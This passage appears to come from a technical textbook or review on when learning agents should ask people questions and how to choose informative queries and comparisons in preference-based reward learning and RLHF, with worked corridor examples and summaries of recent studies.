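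REVOIR looks only one question ahead, so it can miss questions that are useful only in combination. Suppose an agent has one attempt at a two-digit lock, with a reward of 1 for success and a penalty of 0.1 for each question. Learning one digit raises the chance of success from 1 to 10 per cent. This increases the expected reward by 0.09, which is less than the penalty, so the agent guesses and almost certainly fails. Asking for both digits would have given it an expected reward of 0.8 after penalties.

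### What simulated users leave out

Both tests used programs in place of real users. Nine people from the researchers' university checked the simulated user for ambiguous questions by reading recorded conversations and judging whether the last answer would have satisfied them. They agreed with the simulated user in 72 of 89 cases. But of the 18 answers that the simulated user rejected, people rejected only 8. Real users might therefore offer fewer corrections than REVOIR received in the tests.

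Acting first depends heavily on those corrections. In the corridor, it yielded 0.92 because the trainer corrected every wrong choice. If the trainer corrects only half of them and otherwise gives up, it yields 0.76. Acting first beats asking only if the trainer corrects at least 94 per cent of the agent's mistakes.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also simulated inattentive users, who answered a fifth of the requests with remarks like "Just go with your best guess." REVOIR still gave the most accurate final answers, which shows that it can tolerate some useless replies. This is little evidence of how it would handle people who misunderstand a question, change their minds or grow tired of answering.

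Designers also have to guess how much questions will annoy people. For ambiguous questions, REVOIR applied no penalty to a message within a word limit, such as 100 words for the agent and 50 for the user. Its tenth short question therefore carried no more penalty than its first, although some of Simon's teachers disliked being asked after every example. *Teacher-Aware Active Robot Learning* argues that questions chosen only for the robot's benefit can slow teachers down and increase their mistakes, and proposes considering the flow from one question to the next.

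A designer can roughly estimate the penalty from the trainers' own judgments. If they find one correction as tiresome as two questions, for example, a correction should carry twice the penalty of a question, as in the corridor example.

### Asking when progress stalls

An agent that is still learning may be able to tell whether it is improving, even if it has no list of intents to weigh up. *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Muraleedharan and Anamika, 2025) describes SPARQ, a method that tracks a measure of progress, such as a robot's distance from its goal. The agent asks for help if progress gets worse by more than a set amount or fails to improve for a set number of steps. It can make only a fixed number of requests and must wait for a while between them.

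In tests of SPARQ, a simulated robot arm had to pick up a cube. A program played the helper and chose the robot's action whenever the robot asked for help.

| When the robot asked | Success | Share of budget used | Return after subtracting question costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 61% | 0% | 91.1 |
| At random steps | 100% | 12.6% | 196.6 |
| When progress stalled (SPARQ) | 100% | 13.2% | 192.4 |
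| At every step | 100% | 26.6% | 198.4 |

SPARQ performed as well as constant asking with half the help, but so did asking at random. The results show that the robot didn't need constant help, but they don't show that the timing of the help matters. Muraleedharan and Anamika attribute this to the task being so simple that a question is about equally useful at any time. They expect SPARQ to have more of an advantage in harder tasks, but have not yet tested this.

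Under this rule, SPARQ can keep asking after the agent has learned the task. In the corridor, once the agent walks from A to the right-hand house in three steps, it can't improve any further, so SPARQ would count the lack of improvement as a stall. Muraleedharan and Anamika suggest switching off requests once the success rate has stayed high for a while. They also recommend setting the patience, the number of steps without improvement, to between one and two times the length of a typical run.

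### One person, several agents

When several agents work for the same person, each question also delays the answers to the others. In *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) model a person who is available only some of the time and can answer one question per period. Each agent lacks one detail it needs to finish its task. In each period, it can search old records for the detail or work on other parts of the task. It can also send a question, keep searching while it waits, and withdraw the question if it finds the answer.

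Suppose an agent that buys supplies doesn't know the longest delivery time its manager will accept. There is a 50 per cent chance that the old records contain this limit, and if they do, one search will find it. The manager is available in half of all periods. The penalty is 0.1 for a search and 1 for each period of delay, each question and each answer. The table gives the expected total penalty for each of the two ways to start.

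| What else the agent has to do | Search first | Ask first |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.10 | 3.30 |
| One period of other work | 3.60 | 3.55 |

An agent with nothing else to do should search first. An agent with other work should ask first, because an immediate answer would leave it time for that work, whereas a search would use up the period. Asking first raises the chance that the manager has to answer, from 50 to 75 per cent, but lowers the total cost. Wang and colleagues conclude that the number of questions is a poor measure of how well an agent uses a person's attention.

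The order in which the person should answer also depends on all the questions waiting. In one of the paper's examples, one agent has an urgent task whose missing detail is probably in the records, and another has a less urgent task whose detail probably isn't. The person should answer the urgent question first. But if a third agent arrives whose detail only the person can supply, the person should answer the less urgent question first, because the urgent task's agent will probably find its own answer in the meantime, leaving the person free to help the third agent.

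Wang and colleagues developed a policy that penalises each question for the delay it causes other tasks. It estimates this delay from how much the tasks in each pair would hold each other up. In 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks, the policy's cost was on average 0.07 per cent above the lowest possible. Its cost was also 18 to 31 per cent lower than that of simple rules, such as always asking or always searching once before asking.

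They also had language models carry out purchasing tasks under these policies. When the person was rarely available and searching was expensive, the new policy cost 11 per cent less than one that ignored the other agents. When the person was always available, it cost at most 2 per cent less. The person in this test was a script that always answered correctly. The model also did not let agents act on a guess and wait for a correction, the option that made questions unnecessary in the second row of the corridor table.

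### Training an agent to ask

Estimating the value of every question takes a lot of computation each time the agent has to decide. A designer can instead train the agent to recognise when a question is worth asking. *Learning through Dialogue Interactions by Asking Questions* (2016) did this with a program that answered questions. The program received +1 for a correct final answer, −1 for a wrong one, and a penalty for each question it asked its teacher.

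Showing a model good examples may not be enough to teach it when to ask. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, fine-tuned a language model on conversations that included clarifying questions. When they tested it on questions about financial tables, it never asked for clarification. A model instructed to choose between asking and answering did ask, but more often when the query was clear (41 per cent) than when it was ambiguous (33 per cent).

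They then continued training their fine-tuned model with reinforcement learning. The model received a reward for accurate answers and another for questions whose replies made the correct answer more likely. A third reward concerned only the decision to ask:

| | Ambiguous query | Clear query |
|---|---|---|
| The model asks | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| The model answers directly | −0.3 | 0 |

After this training, the model asked about 87 per cent of the ambiguous queries and 26 per cent of the clear ones. It also answered much more accurately. But only about 16 per cent of the queries in this data set are ambiguous, so roughly three out of five of the model's questions were unnecessary. The reward is also fixed at 0.3 regardless of the stakes, so the model learns to ask about trivial ambiguities as readily as about important ones.

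*CLEAT*, by Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), measures the value of a question directly. They stop a conversation and continue it several times from the same point. In some continuations the agent asks a particular question, and in others it carries on as it normally would. The question's value is the difference in average result between the two groups. They train a small model to predict this value, and the agent asks when the prediction is positive.

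One of their examples shows that an informative question doesn't always help an agent decide what to do. The agent has to choose between two flights on the same airline that arrive at different times. Asking which airline the user prefers would reveal something about the user but wouldn't help with the choice, whereas asking when the user has to arrive would.

A question's value also depends on what the agent can do with the answer, and the agent's abilities change during training. An agent that can't yet compare arrival times gains nothing from learning the deadline. Huang and colleagues therefore keep measuring the values of questions as the agent improves. In all six comparisons, this gave better average results than using the values from the start of training. CLEAT also had the highest average score in all ten of the main tests, which included travel planning and customer service. However,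 it can't learn this way from a live user, because it has to repeat the same conversation several times and a person would remember the earlier ones.

Once an agent works with real people, its records can show whether it asks too much or too little. If it asks "Which house?" when it is 60 per cent sure, about 40 per cent of the answers should change where it goes. If only 10 per cent do, the agent is underconfident and is wasting the trainer's time. If it acts without asking only when it is at least 90 per cent sure, but the trainer has to correct a quarter of those choices, it is overconfident and should ask more often.

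## Choosing which question to ask

An agent that has decided to ask must still pick a question. Suppose the agent in the corridor with two houses now assigns equal probability to the trainer wanting either one. It can show the trainer two clips and ask which is better, but for many pairs of clips, the answer would not change those probabilities.

### How much an answer tells the agent

*Entropy* measures uncertainty in bits. If one of two possible outcomes has probability p, the entropy is

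H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, a toss with a 90 per cent chance of heads has 0.47 bits, and a certain outcome has 0. The *information gain* of a question is the amount by which the agent expects the answer to reduce its uncertainty about the reward.

Suppose the trainer picks the better of two clips 90 per cent of the time, and chooses at random when they are equally good. The agent could show a clip of one step right from B and a clip of one step left. Whichever clip the trainer picks, the agent becomes 90 per cent sure of one house. Its uncertainty falls from 1 bit to 0.47, a gain of 0.53 bits.

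The agent could instead show a walk from B to C and back, and a walk from B to A and back. Both waste two steps whichever house the trainer wants, so the trainer has to choose at random. This answer is just as unpredictable as the other one, but the agent learns nothing from it.

An equivalent formula separates the two cases:

information gain = agent's uncertainty about the answer − trainer's uncertainty about the answer

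The last term is an average over the reward functions the agent considers possible.

| Clips | Trainer who wants the right-hand house | Trainer who wants the left-hand house | Agent's uncertainty | Trainer's uncertainty | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step right or one step left | Right, 90% | Left, 90% | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| To C and back, or to A and back | Either, 50% | Either, 50% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
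| One detour or two | One, 90% | One, 90% | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0 |

The best questions are therefore ones that the agent can't predict but the trainer finds easy. The gain also depends on who answers. If the trainer were right only 70 per cent of the time, the question in the top row would yield 0.12 bits, less than a quarter as much. A statistical review also called *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes methods that choose which person to ask as well as which comparison to show them.

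Information gain, unlike the value of information, counts facts that don't affect what the agent does. *Active Inference as Context Acquisition for AI Agents* (Dutta, Ramachandran and Sra, 2026) proves that the two coincide when the agent's task is to report its beliefs and it receives a logarithmic score. Information gain is easier to calculate, and it can assign value to the first of several questions that are useful only together. For example, learning one digit of the two-digit lock provides 3.3 bits but barely improves the next guess.

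Picking the question with the highest gain each time is not always the best plan. A question that splits the possibilities evenly may leave two groups that no remaining question can split well. Dutta and colleagues calculated the best possible strategy for a version of Twenty Questions with a fixed list of attributes. Seven language models, including GPT-5 (since replaced by newer models), made steady progress but asked more questions than that strategy required.

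### Volume removal and unanswerable questions

*Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) describes a program that learned how people want a car to drive by generating pairs of simulated drives and asking which was better. It used a different measure to choose its questions, picking the pair whose answer would remove the most volume from the set of possible reward functions. It learned faster than methods that didn't choose their questions.

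To measure volume, the program multiplies the weight of each reward function by the probability of the answer under that function, without rescaling the weights to add up to 1. In the corridor, each house starts with a weight of 0.5. If the trainer prefers the step right, the weights become 0.45 and 0.05. If the trainer tosses a coin between the two detours, both weights become 0.25. The total falls by half in both cases, so volume removal rates the two questions equally, even though the agent learns nothing from the second answer.

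Bıyık, Sadigh and colleagues proved in *Asking Easy Questions* that a question comparing two identical clips always gets the highest possible score under volume removal. The method had worked in practice because the search usually got stuck before it found this useless optimum, but it still produced questions that were hard to answer. For example, if a robot's ideal speed could be anywhere from 0 to 10 metres per second, the robot may ask whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1. A correct answer would rule out half the range, but nobody can see the difference between those speeds.

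The researchers switched from volume removal to information gain, which gives identical clips the lowest possible score and takes about as much computation. In four simulated tasks, learning was faster with information gain than with volume removal, and the simulated users gave fewer wrong answers. They gave only slightly fewer wrong answers than they did to random questions. Much of the improvement therefore came from no longer seeking out hard questions.

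Fifteen people then answered questions about simulated driving and throwing tasks, and 12 did so for a real robot arm. Each person saw 15 questions from each method in random order. They found the information gain questions easier in all three tasks. In the two simulated tasks, they also preferred the behaviour the robot learned from those questions.

Bıyık and colleagues also let simulated users answer "about equal". In their model, a number δ sets how large a difference must be for the person to notice it:

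P(clip 1 preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^(δ + R₂ − R₁))

With δ = 1, the person picks each of two equally good clips 27 per cent of the time and answers "about equal" the other 46 per cent. If the clips differ by 2, the person picks the better one 73 per cent of the time and the worse one only 5 per cent. The "about equal" option reduced the number of wrong answers, because people who couldn't tell the clips apart no longer had to guess.

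### Asking where reward models disagree

These calculations need a probability for every possible reward function, which is impractical when the reward model is a large neural network. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) instead trained three networks, each on a different random sample of the comparisons collected so far. They generated ten times as many pairs of clips as they needed, used every network to predict the person's choice for each pair, and showed the person the pairs on which the predictions varied most.

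Suppose the three networks predict that the first clip has a 90, 50 and 10 per cent chance of winning. The variance of these predictions is 0.11, so the pair is a good candidate. If all three predict 50 per cent, the variance is 0 and the program skips the pair. Like information gain, disagreement therefore avoids questions where every network gives the two clips even odds.

Christiano and colleagues tested the rule by repeating their experiments on simulated robots and Atari games with randomly chosen pairs and simulated answers. In some tasks, the agent did worse when pairs were chosen by disagreement than when they were chosen at random. They called their rule a crude approximation and suggested using the value of information in future. They didn't explain the failures, but three networks give only a rough estimate of uncertainty, and the networks may disagree most about strange clips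 that hardly matter to the task.

Their model of how people answer also limits how much any question can reveal, because it includes a 10 per cent chance of a random answer, however obvious the choice. In the model, people therefore choose the better clip at most 95 per cent of the time, so when two reward functions are equally likely, one comparison of clips gives at most 0.71 bits of information about which is correct.

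### Asking about what the demonstrations left out

A robot often begins with some demonstrations, which it can use to decide what to ask. People rarely attend to everything at once when they demonstrate a task. For example, someone showing a robot how to carry coffee may keep the cup well away from a laptop but forget to keep it away from people.

Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, describe a robot that looks for such gaps. Its reward function is a weighted sum of *features*, such as the distance to the laptop and how upright the cup is. The method has four steps:

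1. The robot sorts the features into those the demonstrations taught well, those they neglected, and those irrelevant to the task. It detects neglected features from the variation in the demonstrations, and a language model identifies irrelevant ones.
2. It corrects its *prior*, meaning its beliefs before it asks anything. It keeps what it learned about the well-taught features and sets the weights of irrelevant ones close to zero. For the neglected features, it makes the prior flat, so that no weight is more likely than another.
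3. It picks the comparison with the highest information gain. Most of its uncertainty now concerns the neglected features, so it tends to pick clips that differ in those.
4. It tells the person which features it is unsure about and asks them to focus on these. It then treats the answer as evidence about those features alone.

Flattening the prior matters because a robot with an overconfident, wrong prior can overlook the question it most needs to ask. Suppose two clips differ only in how far the cup stays from a person, by 4 units in total. Careless demonstrations might produce a prior that limits this feature's weight to either −0.1 or +0.1. The logistic preference model would then predict an answer close to a coin toss, and the question's expected information gain would be 0.03 bits. If the prior allowed weights of −0.5 or +0.5 instead, the expected gain would be 0.47 bits.

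The researchers tested the method on two simulated tasks with a robot arm, covering every case in which the demonstrations neglected one or two of the four relevant features. They compared it with a robot that also used information gain but kept its original beliefs. The corrected prior did 13.0 per cent better on average after 5 questions and 11.3 per cent better after 10. The largest gap was 30.8 per cent, after 4 questions. In that case, the robot was carrying a kitchen utensil, and the demonstrations had neglected both the utensil's distance from a person and whether it pointed at them.

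Sometimes the robot misclassified a feature the person had taught well as neglected. It then discarded good information and started at a disadvantage that lasted until the answers replaced what it had lost.

In a user study with the coffee task, twelve people each tried all four combinations of the original or corrected prior, with and without explanations, and answered 10 questions for each of two neglected features. The corrected prior and the explanations each significantly improved the learned reward (p < 0.001 for both), and each helped more when combined with the other. The effects were very large, with a partial eta squared (maximum 1) of 0.92 for the prior and 0.87 for the explanations.

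Explanations also made the questions easier to answer, clarified their purpose and reduced the workload. But participants didn't feel significantly better able to express what the robot needed to learn, and their rankings of the four versions showed no significant preference. One participant wasn't sure how much priority to give the named feature, and another liked balancing the features without guidance.

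The researchers gave the robot the correct list of neglected features, so the study didn't test whether it can identify them by itself. They also told participants the aims of the task and showed them three examples of good behaviour, so everyone was teaching the same known reward.

Explanations can also hurt performance if the robot keeps giving them. In the simulations with one neglected feature, performance peaked after a few explained questions and then declined. The answers showed how the person felt about that feature but not how to weigh it against the others. Merker and colleagues suggest widening the person's focus as the robot learns, but haven't yet tested this.

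### Choosing answers for people to compare

Developers of language models collect far more comparisons than robot trainers do, so even a modest saving per comparison could matter. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter model that wrote 16 answers to each prompt. A reward model with 100 small networks on top of a shared large one predicted which answer would win in each pair. The program then requested a choice between the answers in the pair for which the 100 predictions varied most.

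In one example, the task was to classify a remark about drinking water as positive or negative. The responses in the lowest-variance pair, "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", mean the same thing. The highest-variance pair was "positive" and "Neutral.", so choosing between them would reveal something about the rater's judgment.

This method needed fewer than 20,000 choices to match a standard one that used 200,000. Asghari and colleagues also predict that a million choices with this method would match a billion with the standard one, but they extrapolated the curves far beyond their data to get this figure.

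Question selection explains only part of the tenfold saving. The standard method collected all its comparisons from the original model before training. The new method updated the model after every 64 choices and used a small adjustment that stopped performance from collapsing. A version that made the same updates but picked pairs at random also did much better than the standard method.

The rater was a program as well, a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro. Its choices followed the same logistic formula that the learning method assumed, and it also graded the finished models. The experiment therefore doesn't show how many fewer choices the method would need from human raters.

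Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, compared selected and random pairs more directly. They trained models with up to 7 billion parameters by direct preference optimization, collecting new comparisons as the models changed. To select pairs, they first took the prompts for which the model's output was most uncertain, then the pairs with the largest predicted difference in reward. AI judges chose the preferred response in each pair.

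Selection did not consistently improve how often the judges preferred the trained model to the original, but it did protect one small model's accuracy on general tests. That accuracy barely changed after training on selected pairs, but after training on random pairs it fell by 10 to 12 points on average with two of the judges, because some runs collapsed.

These results are compatible with those of Asghari and colleagues, because Oh and colleagues updated the model continuously in both conditions and tested only one selection rule. That rule is also a weak way to gain information, because when the model predicts a large difference between two answers, it already assigns a high probability to one of them winning.

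### Letting people choose what to compare

People can also look for informative comparisons themselves. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues, 2025) presents an interface that arranges clips in a circular tree, with similar behaviours close together. The user picks two groups of clips and says which group is better. The program can suggest groups on which its reward models disagree, but the user can ignore these suggestions.

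Each answer produces as many preferences as there are clips in the larger group, so a group of six and a group of four would give six preferences. The researchers also tried using every possible pair, which would be 24 in this example, but the agents often got stuck in mediocre behaviour.

Ten people with experience in reinforcement learning trained a simulated one-legged robot to hop, spending 21 minutes with this interface and 21 with ordinary pairs.

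| | Pairs | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences collected | Baseline | 86.7% more |
| Preferences that contradicted the true reward | 12.8% | 10.8% |
| Average reward of the trained robot | 648 | 1,043 |

The robot did better with groups in seven of the ten cases, but the sample was too small for the difference in reward to be statistically significant. Participants also found the group interface harder to use and more mentally demanding.

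In simulations on six tasks, groups had a significant 69 per cent advantage over pairs. However, the simulated user chose the groups by looking at the true rewards, which no real user can do. The simulated user also supplied more preferences with groups, 690 on average instead of 400. When the researchers equalised the number of preferences, the advantage was no longer significant. Groups that the program chose by disagreement alone did worse than pairs.

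### When choosing questions backfires

Every method that calculates information gain relies on a model of how people answer. Suppose the agent in the corridor assumes that trainers judge clips by partial return. A step right from B and a step left from B both have a reward of −1, so the agent predicts that the trainer is equally likely to choose either clip. It therefore calculates a gain of 0 for this pair, which is the best question in the first table. It will never ask that question, so the trainer has no chance to prove the assumption wrong. An agent that picked pairs at random would sometimes show those two clips and could notice that the answers weren't evenly split.

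Some questions are hard to answer for reasons the model does not account for. Christiano and colleagues found that their agent never learned to complete the first level of the Atari game Qbert from people's answers, and they suspect that clips of one or two seconds were too confusing to judge. A similar problem can affect comparisons of written answers. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) found that some established selection methods did worse than random choice because they paired two good answers that differed little in quality. Methods designed to pair answers with a clear gap in quality did better.

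Selection can also give the agent a biased sample of behaviour. Early in training, a robot learning to walk mostly falls over. Kompatscher and colleagues point out that if people only compare standing with lying on the ground, the robot will learn to stand still. It also needs to learn that crawling forward is better than lying still. Choosing cleverly among old clips can't fill such gaps. When Christiano and colleagues collected all their comparisons at the start of training, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and kept the same rally going endlessly.

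The cost of computing which questions to ask can cancel out the saving in human time. In the study by Oh and colleagues, each round of selection and training took about 20 times as long as with random pairs. Christiano and colleagues estimated in 2017 that training an Atari agent cost about $25 in computing and $36 in labour at the US minimum wage. If selection had tripled the computing bill, the extra $50 would have exceeded the cost of all the labels. *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2018) reduces the computing time per question by choosing several questions at once, but it can't use the answers to earlier questions in a batch to choose later ones.

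A designer can guard against these failures by choosing perhaps one question in five at random. The random questions show how well the reward model predicts ordinary comparisons, which the other questions can't show because the program chose them for being unusual. If the model becomes more confident but gets no better at predicting the answers to the random questions, the selection rule is probably choosing questions about too narrow a range of behaviour.

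As with the labels in Advise, the designer can also repeat a few of the agent's questions later in the session, with the clips in the opposite order. If the two answers agree only about half the time, the agent is choosing questions that the trainer can't answer.
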